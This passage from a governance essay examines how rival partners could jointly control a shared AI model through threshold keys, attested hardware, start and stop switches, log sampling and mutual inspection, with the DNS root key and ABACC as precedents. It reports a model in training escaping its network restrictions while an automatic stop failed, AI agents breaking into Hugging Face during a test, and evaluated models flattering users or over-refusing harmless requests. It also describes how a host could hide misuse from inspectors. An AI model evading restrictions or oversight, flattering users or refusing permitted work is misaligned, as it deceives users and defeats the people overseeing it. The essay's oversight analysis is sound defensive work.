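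Collusion is worse, because it is deliberate. If C depends on A for its sales and lends A its key whenever A asks, A needs only one more key under the three-key rule. The chance that at least one of B's and D's keys is compromised is nearly 10 per cent.

### From a key to a running system

The most direct use of a divided key is to encrypt the model weights with it. A thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it without k shares of the key. But under ordinary encryption, a machine must decrypt the weights before the system can run, and whoever controls that machine may then be able to copy them.

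With a threshold signature, the partners never have to put the key together. The secretariat computes a short digital fingerprint of the new version. Each partner that approves uses its share to compute part of a signature on the fingerprint, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. If anyone alters the file later, the fingerprint no longer matches. The signed package has to include the list of tools and safeguards as well as the weights. Otherwise, A could attach the payment tool to a model that the others had approved without it. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for one such scheme, FROST, in 2024, and firms that store cryptocurrency use similar schemes so that no single employee can move the money.

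Both methods assume that A's machines check the signature and do not release the decrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to justify that assumption. A processor with this feature keeps a program and its data in a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's fingerprint and signs a statement of it, called an attestation, with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. B's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprint against the list of approved software. B sends its share of the decryption key only if both match, over a connection that ends inside the protected area.

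Confidential computing appears to slow AI systems only slightly. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested Nvidia's H100 chips and found that it slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent, and the largest models hardly at all. Some of these researchers worked for a company that sells such services, and they did not test training across thousands of linked chips. Attestation already works on a large scale. Since 2024, Apple's devices have used it to check the software on the company's AI servers before sending them a user's request.

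Apple, however, is protecting its users' data from its own staff, while a consortium would be protecting the weights from their host. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described shared governance through such hardware as hypothetical and called for demonstrations. No demonstration between rival developers is publicly known. Attestation also establishes only which software is running, so it will still be correct if the approved software has a fault that lets weights out. It provides no information about machines that A hasn't connected to the scheme.

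A's physical access to the machine, and the time A has to attack it, weaken the guarantee further. Chipmakers generally don't promise protection against every attack under those conditions. The problem is smaller if the secretariat or a neutral company guards the building.

### Computing without assembling the weights

Two cryptographic methods would let the partners use the model without the whole of it ever being readable on any one machine. The first is secure multi-party computation. Suppose one of the weights is 7 and the four partners hold the numbers 12, −9, 1 and 3. Three of these are random and the fourth is chosen to make the total 7, so no single number reveals the weight. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, each partner doubles its own number, giving 24, −18, 2 and 6, which add up to 14. The model can't produce an answer unless every partner takes part.

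Multiplication is easy when the input is known. After the first steps of the calculation, however, the partners must divide both numbers among them, and each multiplication then requires them to exchange messages. A large model performs billions of multiplications for each word. *PUMA* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) took about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a short word, from a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 100-word answer would have taken about eleven hours. Later systems are faster, but not fast enough to run a frontier model as a commercial service.

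The second method, homomorphic encryption, lets a host calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. A could then run the model without being able to read it, and the partners would jointly decrypt each result. This takes fewer messages but far more computation. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimated that multiplication takes more than 1,000 times as much computation with homomorphic encryption, and more than 24 times as much with multi-party computation, as it does without encryption. Both methods have improved since, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed demonstrating their use for shared control as future work.

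### Splitting the model

Martic and Leike's team, mostly at DeepMind, thought this overhead ruled out both methods for training large models. They proposed giving each party a different part of the model instead. A neural network calculates in layers, so A might hold the first layer and B the rest. A passes the data through its layer and sends the result to B. B finishes the calculation, works out the error and sends back the corrections for A's layer. Neither can run or train the model alone.

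This takes much less computation than cryptography, but it offers no proof of security. A partner who has most of the model might train a replacement for the missing part. To measure how much training that would take, Martic and colleagues trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, reset one part of each to fresh values, and retrained them until they recovered their original performance. They divided the amount of retraining by the amount of original training, using whichever available method needed the least retraining. A result of 1 would mean that having the rest of the model saved the partner no training compared with starting from scratch.

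For the two image classifiers, full recovery took about 40 per cent as much training as the original, and partial recovery often took much less. The game-playing agents were harder to complete, because without the missing layer they could not play well enough to generate useful experience. Completing one agent became much easier when it kept its stored experience. The difficulty depended on the type and position of the missing parameters, and hardly at all on their number. Giving A 40 per cent of the parameters and D 10 per cent would therefore not give A four times as much bargaining power as D.

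These results support only a modest claim, because they come from small models of the 2010s, none of them a language model, and the researchers warned that faster retraining methods probably exist. Even so, a partial obstacle reduces a partner's incentive to steal the system. Suppose the four-partner system cost 50 units to train. If A stole all but one layer and had to spend 20 units to complete the system, A's gain would fall from 60 to 40, and the detection probability needed to keep A honest without a bond would fall from 0.60 to 0.50.

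Related work on split networks has since mostly aimed to keep data private, and six years later *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found few studies of splitting as a form of shared governance. In practice, splitting slows the system. If each of the four partners runs its part at its own site and a message between sites takes 20 milliseconds, messages add at least 80 milliseconds to every token. Each partner can also stop the system by switching off its part, so each has a veto over anything the system does.

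| Mechanism | What it prevents | Slowdown | State in 2026 | Who must still be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | One partner using the key alone | Negligible | Routine | Whoever creates or reassembles the key |
| Threshold signatures | An unapproved version passing as approved | Under a second, plus the wait for signers | Commercial use | Whoever controls the machines that check signatures |
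| Encrypted weights | Use of a stolen file | Small, mainly when loading | Routine | Whoever controls the machine after decryption |
| Confidential computing | The host's staff reading the weights | Below 7% in the H100 test | Commercial use, but not known between rivals sharing a model | The chipmaker, the authors of the approved software and the site's guards |
| Model splitting | Immediate use of an incomplete copy | Travel time between sites | Research | Partners able to rebuild the missing part |
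| Multi-party computation | Any partner seeing or using the whole model | Very large | Research on smaller models | Enough partners not to pool their shares |
| Homomorphic encryption | The host reading the weights | Very large | Research on smaller models | The holders of the decryption key |

For now, the practical choice is to combine the first four. The partners jointly sign a version of the system, keep it encrypted, and release the key only to machines that attest that they are running the approved software.

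### The keys to the internet's root

Threshold control has been used in public since 2010 in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of computers. Digital signatures let software detect forged DNS entries, and all of them ultimately depend on one key for the root, the top of the system. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its affiliate PTI. A separate company, Verisign, holds another key for daily signing.

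IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outsiders, called Crypto Officers, to activate the key. They must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The key stays inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Another seven outsiders hold shares of a separate key that protects the backups, and five of them are needed to recover it. Under the earlier 5 per cent assumptions, at least three of the seven would be available 99.999 per cent of the time, with a 0.4 per cent chance of joint compromise. Requiring five of seven lowers the risk of compromise to 0.0006 per cent and availability to 99.6 per cent. The lower threshold suits regular work, with the higher one reserved for disaster recovery, which may never be needed.

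IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) separates the roles of administrator, safe controllers, witnesses and Crypto Officers. About four times a year, enough people in these roles meet for a ceremony that normally produces three months of signatures. One person can open the safe that holds the equipment, and another can open the safe with the deposit boxes that hold the officers' smart cards. Each officer brings the key to one box. The policy requires enough officers to stay in the room for as long as the signing device is active.

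The administrator follows a published script that lists every step, and any participant can interrupt. Staff stream the event, record any departure from the script, and post the evidence afterwards. For the ceremony of 12 November 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the computer logs and a copy of the operating system. An outside sceptic can therefore check much of what happened. B and D would benefit from similar records of each approval, although the partners would have to keep some footage and logs private.

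*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) explains that the designers of the root key ceremonies worried mainly about undetected access, because they can replace the key if they learn that someone has reached it. An AI consortium can't undo a theft of its model's weights this way, because the thief's copy keeps working. The root key is also needed only for occasional signatures and can stay in a safe between them, while an AI model's weights have to be in use all day. A ceremony can therefore protect the decision to release a version of the model, but not the version while it is running.

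### When the quorum was in trouble

On 11 February 2020, the day before a key-signing ceremony, the lock on a safe in California failed, and a locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe. Keeping the quorum together was harder, because the officers had flights home. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of them, reports that three could stay, exactly the number required. They completed the ceremony on the evening of 15 February. The existing signatures were valid for long enough to cover the delay.

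The pandemic then threatened the April ceremony. ICANN had chosen officers from around the world to make conspiring hard, and now they couldn't travel. Davies called this dispersal "your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat". The plans allowed for a ceremony with fewer officers than usual, but did not clearly define when the staff could use that exception.

Four officers sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area and took part by video. Only seven people were in the facility. ICANN moved the ceremony from Virginia to California and signed nine months of material instead of three. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, signing the extra months meant that nobody would have to meet again that year. ICANN's board approved the plan, and the public could watch.

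For a time, employees of the operator held more than enough credentials to activate the key. Myasoedov (2020) had objected on a mailing list that using credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the model. The objection seems too pessimistic in hindsight, since ICANN had explained the change in advance and let the officers watch and interrupt. But the arrangement worked because people already trusted ICANN. If A asked B, C and D to lend their keys to A's staff during an emergency, A would be asking them to give up joint control. The consortium should name deputies in advance for each key holder, none of whom work for the host.

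Replacing the key is also slow, because software worldwide has to recognise the new one. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), ICANN planned the first replacement for October 2017 but carried it out in 2018. The second took place on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry, reports that ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone to plan, although it was looking into reports that some systems had been affected. The November logs include signatures for reversing the change as well as for continuing it. Partners releasing a new model could likewise sign permission in advance to return to the previous version.

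### A shared start switch

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested applying multi-party control to the chips themselves, so that a risky training run could start only after several parties had unlocked the computing power for it. They compared this with the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open.

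The advantage of a start switch is that the others don't have to catch A during an unauthorized run. A large training run needs many chips in one place and takes weeks or months, so waiting a day for signatures adds little delay. A start switch also fails more safely than a stop switch, because a broken start switch usually keeps the run from beginning, while a broken stop switch lets it continue.

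This scheme faces serious objections. Someone has to decide which training runs need approval. A limit based on computing power would miss important ones, because teaching an existing model to make payments takes far less computation than training it from scratch. The partners also have to decide before the run, when they know the plan but not what the finished model will be able to do. Each keyholder can withhold approval to win concessions, and a government could use its key to favour its own companies. Finally, the switch covers only the chips that have it, so if A already has a usable copy of the weights, it can train them on other machines.

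These objections are a reason for the four-partner venture to put a start switch on the shared machines for every run that changes the weights, whatever its size, with standing approval for routine experiments. The switch should also require renewed approval while a run continues. DNS signatures are valid for at most 21 days, so an old approval can't last indefinitely. A training run could likewise need a new permit every week, and save its work and stop if none arrives. B could then stop a run by withholding its signature, instead of sending a command that A might block.

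The permits should allow more than one day for each renewal. If any three holders must sign on one particular day each week, there is a 52 per cent chance that ordinary absence makes them miss at least one renewal in a year. If they can try again the next day, and their availability on the two days is independent, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

### Kill switches for every founder

Under Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", each of the nine founding countries would, if technically feasible, hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of all nine would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are mainly meant to stop the United States, which would host half the computing power, from taking over the project once it had built AGI.

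If the founders were as independent as the key holders in the earlier calculation, the six needed to decrypt the weights would be available 99.94 per cent of the time, and the chance that six keys were compromised would be about one in a million. But governments form alliances. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and if they acted together they would need only one more founder to decrypt the weights. Six of the other eight founders could also decrypt the weights without the United States, which might not accept that because it holds 52 per cent of the equity.

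Once the founders have decrypted the weights for use, their protection depends on the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. The kill switches are supposed to protect the weights at this stage, but they would have to work against the government that controls the site. They might delay a takeover, but they would not recover a copy that someone had already moved elsewhere. The draft treaty in the same note mentions neither the switches nor the encryption, so a country relying on them would have to get them added to the treaty.

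Founders might also stop the system for poor reasons. If any founder can do so alone, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so needlessly in a given year, there is a 37 per cent chance of at least one needless shutdown that year. Deliberate threats may be a greater problem. The eight smaller founders would each hold about 1.9 per cent of the equity on average. Suppose one of them threatens to shut the system down, which would cost the project 10 units, unless it receives a contract worth 1 unit. That founder would lose less than 0.2 units as a shareholder by carrying out the threat, so the others have to take the threat seriously.

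The mandate's 72-hour limit on a pause by one partner would weaken such threats without slowing the first response to an emergency. The partners could also require anyone who orders a pause to give written reasons within a day. If the independent members find that a partner used a pause to bargain, that partner would lose the right to order one alone for a year. An honest false alarm should carry no penalty, because people who fear punishment will wait for certainty. Partners will also have less to lose by acting early if a pause can disconnect a single tool and let payments already in progress finish safely.

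### The stop that failed at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an automatic stop failed at OpenAI. A research model in training, tasked with identifying the author of a blog post, got past its network restrictions and began questioning a public chatbot. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's technical report, the first outside reply arrived at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. The automatic stop should have ended the run, but staff had to do so by hand at 12:34.

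Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* gives almost the same sequence, with an alert within 15 minutes and a manual stop about two and a half hours later. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary, also reports that the model ran for more than two hours after the failure. The details appear to come from OpenAI, so these accounts don't independently confirm one another. But the main facts are probably right, because the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own safeguards. The incident seems to have done little harm.

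The monitoring worked, and a person saw the alert within minutes. Most of the delay came afterwards. According to OpenAI, the failure of the automatic stop caused confusion about whether to end the run. This happened inside one company with one chain of command. In a consortium, A's engineer might also wonder whether stopping the run needed B's agreement, or whether C would complain about the lost work.

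The partners can agree beforehand that if the automatic stop fails, whoever is on duty should end the run at once, and the committee can decide later whether to restart it. The secretariat should have its own way to cut off the machines that doesn't depend on A's software. Key ceremonies are too slow for this, since even an emergency ceremony for the DNS root takes place about 48 to 72 hours after the announcement, according to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*.

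They should also test the stop often, on the real machines. A mechanism that fails 22 per cent of the time would still pass twelve monthly tests in a row about once in twenty attempts. With 52 weekly tests, the corresponding failure rate is under 6 per cent. That is still too high for the only safeguard against an irreversible breach, so the partners need a second stop that doesn't depend on the same software, power supply or staff as the first.

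## Inspecting one another's conduct

Stop switches are useful only if somebody notices a reason to use them. Signed approvals can keep A from running an unapproved version of the system, but A's engineers can still misuse the approved one. They might have it write code for A's own products, or let a contractor keep an account after the contract ends. The other partners can discover this only from records and from people, and A keeps most of the records and employs most of the people.

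### What to check

| What the partners need to know | Evidence | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the system, and for what | Logs of each session, with the user, time, task and tools | Unlogged sessions, or a false statement of purpose |
| Whether the weights changed | Fingerprint of the running file, training records, computing time | Training on other machines |
| Whether the instructions changed | Dated copies of the specification, standing instructions and tool list | Instructions that a user types into one session |
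| Who has access | List of accounts, compared with lists of staff and contractors | Shared passwords |
| Whether copies exist | List of running copies, records of large outgoing transfers, inventory of drives | Copies made before monitoring began |
| What has gone wrong | Automatic alerts, customers' complaints, staff interviews | Incidents that staff settle among themselves |

With attestation, D can check from its own office whether the fingerprint of the weights matches the approved one. A user's purpose is much harder to establish. A log may record that the system wrote 4,000 lines of code for one of A's engineers, but not whose product the code went into. To find that out, an inspector would have to read A's project records or ask the engineer.

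No record can prove that a copy doesn't exist, so the partners should also make copying slow. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, someone could send them out of the building in a little over two hours. If the partners cap outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, sending them takes more than nine days, and the inspectors should notice a connection that runs at its limit for that long. The cap still leaves room for about 300 short text answers a second. It doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, which the guards have to prevent.

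### How many sessions to read

Suppose the system logs 10,000 sessions in a quarter, 20 of them unauthorised. The secretariat reads n sessions drawn at random and always recognises an unauthorised one. Each unauthorised session has a chance of 1 − n/10,000 of staying out of the sample, and the culprit escapes only if all 20 stay out. The detection probability is therefore very nearly

p = 1 − (1 − n/10,000)²⁰

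Without a bond, D stays honest only if the probability of detection is at least 0.86, which requires the secretariat to read about 930 sessions a quarter. If D posts a bond of 30, a probability of 0.60 is enough, and the secretariat can reach it by reading about 450. At ten minutes a session, the bond saves about 80 hours of reading a quarter.

| Unauthorised sessions among 10,000 | Sessions to read for p = 0.86 | Sessions to read for p = 0.60 |
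|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,600 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 930 | 450 |
| 100 | 190 | 90 |

Reading sessions at random is likely to catch repeated misuse but can easily miss a single act. If one session is enough to copy the weights, the secretariat would have to read nearly everything to catch it, so it should examine every session that touches the weights and sample the rest. It can also sample more heavily where misuse is more likely. If all 20 unauthorised sessions are among the 2,000 that A's own engineers ran, reading about 185 of those gives the same 0.86 chance of finding at least one. A could respond by moving its misuse into accounts that look like customers', so part of the sample should always come from everywhere else.

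Inspectors also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the unauthorised sessions they read, they need to read about 1,850 sessions instead of 930. If 1 per cent of honest sessions look suspicious, a sample of 930 produces about nine false alarms. A should be able to explain each one before anybody calls it a breach.

Software can read faster than people, but it may not yet read well enough. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Three outside researchers investigated, spending six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results from the agents they used were often wrong, overconfident or missing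 important details. An AI reader could still pick out sessions for a person to check, provided it is regularly tested on sessions whose status the secretariat already knows.

### When the host controls the evidence

The calculation assumes that the unauthorised sessions are in the log. If A has removed half of them, reading 930 sessions gives a detection probability of 0.62 instead of 0.86. If A has removed them all, the probability is zero however many sessions the secretariat reads. It is also zero if A chooses which 930 sessions the secretariat reads and leaves out the unauthorised ones.

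The partners can detect deleted log entries if each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that removing one breaks the chain, and if copies go to B, C and D every hour. A could still run a session without logging it, so the secretariat also needs a separate measure of how much the machines were used. A thousand chips provide 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the logged work and recorded idle time add up to 2.1 million, 60,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, enough to run 100 chips for 25 days. A power meter that A doesn't control would help to show whether the chips recorded as idle were in fact idle.

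The partners should draw the sample after the logs are complete, using a random number that none of them can control. To produce it, each of the four picks a number below 10,000, adds random characters so that nobody can guess the number by trial, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the result. Then all four reveal their numbers and add them up. If the numbers are 4,210, 8,833, 307 and 6,118, the sum is 19,468, and dropping the ten-thousands digit gives the random number 9,468. The result is random as long as at least one partner honestly picks its number at random. A partner that has seen the others' numbers might refuse to reveal its own, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

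### Who should inspect

B could post one of its own engineers at A's data centre. The engineer would understand the system and might notice things that no log contains, such as a locked room or a team that has stopped coming to lunch. But the engineer would also learn A's training methods, which would make a stolen copy of the system more useful to B. A similar problem came up in comments on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in July 2026. One reader wanted Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American AI laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another objected that if someone then discovered a very efficient way to build a dangerous AI, both governments would know it and either could use it in secret.

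The joint secretariat has no product of its own to improve, and its staff can compare what they see across all four partners, though they could leave to work for one of them. An outside evaluator brings specialist skill and is more credible to the public, but knows less about the venture and may hope for more work from whoever pays. The partners can use more than one kind of inspector. Argentina and Brazil have used all three together for more than thirty years.

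### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the early 1980s Argentina and Brazil both had military governments, and both were learning to enrich uranium outside international inspection. Argentina revealed its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1983, and Brazil announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium too. Each government told the other before it made the news public. By 1987 both countries had civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina and José Sarney in Brazil, who visited each other's plants that year and the next.

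In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country appoints two members of its governing commission. The secretariat is in Rio de Janeiro, and its two top posts alternate between the countries. ABACC can call on roughly 100 inspectors, about half from each country, who inspect the other country's plants. Most have jobs in their national nuclear organisations and work for ABACC during missions, so they often know from their work at home how such plants operate.

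At a plant, inspectors compare the operator's books with its declarations, weigh containers, measure uranium enrichment, and check seals and cameras. ABACC carries out roughly 100 inspections a year at about 70 installations, an average of one or two each, though enrichment plants get far more than small laboratories.

Outsiders had little reason to rely on Argentina's and Brazil's assurances about each other. In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Under the agreement, which took effect in 1994, the IAEA inspects alongside ABACC but reaches its own conclusions. The two agencies share some equipment to save money, so one faulty instrument could mislead both.

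The hardest dispute was over Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende, where in 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges, which stood behind panels. Brazil said the design was valuable and secret. Some foreign critics suspected it was hiding where the design came from, perhaps because the machines resembled Urenco's, and others worried that Iran would demand the same treatment. After months of talks, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves leading to and from the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges.

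The compromise worked because inspectors needed to know whether uranium went missing or left the plant more highly enriched than Brazil had declared, and they could check this by measuring what went in and out. A could make a similar bargain to keep the code of its other products hidden, as long as the secretariat can examine every account, every outgoing connection and the total computing time.

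Researchers give several reasons why ABACC has lasted. Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler, who published a joint interview with former officials of both countries in 2015, stress the trust that grew between leaders and between scientists before any treaty existed. The terms were also easy to accept, since neither country had to give up enrichment. Both later found ABACC useful for resisting the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stricter inspection rules, which neither has adopted. In 2011 the group of countries that export nuclear technology agreed to accept membership of ABACC in place of the Protocol for the time being. However, neither country seems to have badly wanted a bomb after 1991, so it is unclear how ABACC would cope with a determined cheat.

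The four-partner venture lacks two of ABACC's advantages. First, an Argentine inspector who behaves badly in Brazil can expect a Brazilian inspector to do the same in Argentina, but B, C and D have no shared machines for A to inspect. They could restore some balance by opening their own use of the system to the same checks. Second, ABACC can detect missing uranium because the amount on hand no longer matches the records, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing.

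### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

AI companies have inspected one another once, in a limited way. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Each used the same online interface that paying developers use, and each relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked the tests.

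*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and ran the same tests on two of its own. In the largest test, a copy of Anthropic's Claude played the user in long conversations with each model, starting from 250 written scenarios. Another copy then scored about 1,250 conversations per comparison, usually with no indication of which model it was judging.

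No model showed the kind of hostility that would have most alarmed the testers. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as developing spyware. All the models except o3 flattered users to some degree, and all of them, including o3, sometimes encouraged people who seemed to have delusions. o3 refused harmless requests more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did, in about 4 per cent of the extreme scenarios compared with less than 1 per cent.

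OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were very good at following their operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards, although part of the gap in one test came from mistakes by the automatic grader. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of difficult factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more false statements.

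Neither company treated the results as a fair ranking. OpenAI had developed some of its attacks against its own models and reused them unchanged on Claude, which may have other weaknesses. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and their software was incompatible with o3-pro, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which was sensible but also gave each a chance to object.

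The exercise still supports letting rivals inspect each other's products, since each side found faults in the other's and published results favourable to its competitor. OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues wrote that such coordination takes a lot of organising and would stay a small part of their work.

As a model for inspecting A, though, it covers only one kind of evidence. B could use such tests to learn how the system behaves when B questions it, but not what A's engineers did with another copy on the same afternoon.

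### Musk's proposal

In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies routinely let competitors run safety tests on their models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He compared this to having competitors mark your homework and admitted it might not be perfect. He also said the other companies had not agreed.

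A competitor has the skill to find a fault and equally good commercial reasons to look hard and to exaggerate what it finds. If each of eight rivals has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly raising the alarm over a model, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will. Musk's examiners would only raise the alarm, so their mistakes would do less damage than if they could block a model. In a consortium, B could test a new version in the same way, but the committee should ask B for the test itself so that the secretariat can repeat it.

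### Evaluators inside the company

Rivals seem more willing to give access to an outsider than to one another. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), this included the raw text of the models' reasoning. Anthropic's researchers did not have access to that text when they tested OpenAI's models the previous year. This favours a neutral inspector over B's engineer.

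Anthropic acted first on the promise of employee-like access that Amodei and Altman had each made in September. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it had begun giving METR such access by 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received office space, company computers and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits. Those limits make sense for a study of the models' risks, but they would be a serious gap for B, who wants to know whether some of A's "customers" are A's own engineers.

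The sampling example suggests that a small team can do a great deal when it knows what a breach looks like and can sample from a complete list. One person could review the 930 sessions in about four weeks. METR's team has no such list, because it is looking for problems that nobody has described yet. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he is probably right about this kind of work.

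OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi details the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's own tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

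OpenAI said it would share materials including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of its models with assessors when an assessment needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticized the limits on assessors' access in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that they can't read the company's internal messages, that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

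OpenAI gave real access without being legally required to, but much less than an employee has. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That question is the nearest equivalent to what B, C and D want to know about A. The specimen mandate's right to interview any employee or contractor would matter a great deal here, because people who have seen a breach are unlikely to be on a list that A has approved.

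Payment is another weak point. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect a laboratory with which they have other significant business. Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan and colleagues raised the problem of evaluators' incentives in 2023 and proposed an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators to coordinate the testing of dangerous AI. That consortium would examine many companies' separate systems, but the four partners could also organise evaluation together. If they pay into one fund and the secretariat picks the evaluator, A can't reward a lenient evaluator with a second contract.

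### Plan A and the limits of counting chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, who described Microsoft's Indian test, applies mutual inspection to whole countries. It recommends that the United States and China hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Under the inspection scheme described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and send them all to secure data centres that each side can audit. Controlling new chips is the easier part, because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them.

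In the scenario, each side would install monitoring devices in the other's data centres, and each could destroy much of the other's computing power if the deal collapsed. A group of governments called the Consortium would decide which kinds of training are too dangerous. The scenario gives far less detail about how the Consortium would decide. In one dispute, the outcome depends on a majority of countries weighted by their bargaining power, which is close to having no rule.

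Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan still depends on trust. Each country would have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the body that settles disputes, and the other country's first declaration of its chips. The plan aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but by its own assessment, many of the systems it needs don't exist.

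A related objection is that hardware is easier to verify than conduct. A meter can show that 60,000 chip-hours are missing from A's records, but somebody has to decide whether that is a bookkeeping error or a secret training run. A will say it was an error, and C, which sells through A, may prefer to believe it. Plan A relies on incentives to keep countries honest. These can make deliberate cheating unprofitable, but they don't stop anyone from interpreting ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them.

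Meters are still worth having, since arguing about 60,000 missing chip-hours is better than never hearing of them. The partners can also leave less room for interpretation by agreeing on rules before they know whom the rules will hurt. They might require the secretariat to open an inquiry whenever more than 1 per cent of computing time is unexplained. The missing hours in the example are 2.8 per cent, so A's friends would have no vote on whether to investigate.

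### Trade secrets

Friedman also mentions that inspections can serve as cover for spying, which is the usual reason for refusing them. Plan A deals with this partly by making AI research public, so there is less to spy on. Four companies that make money from a closed system can't do the same.

The same document can be useful to both an inspector and a competitor. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking secrets. Anthropic and METR settled on more generous terms. According to NDTV, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. But evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need permission to publish.

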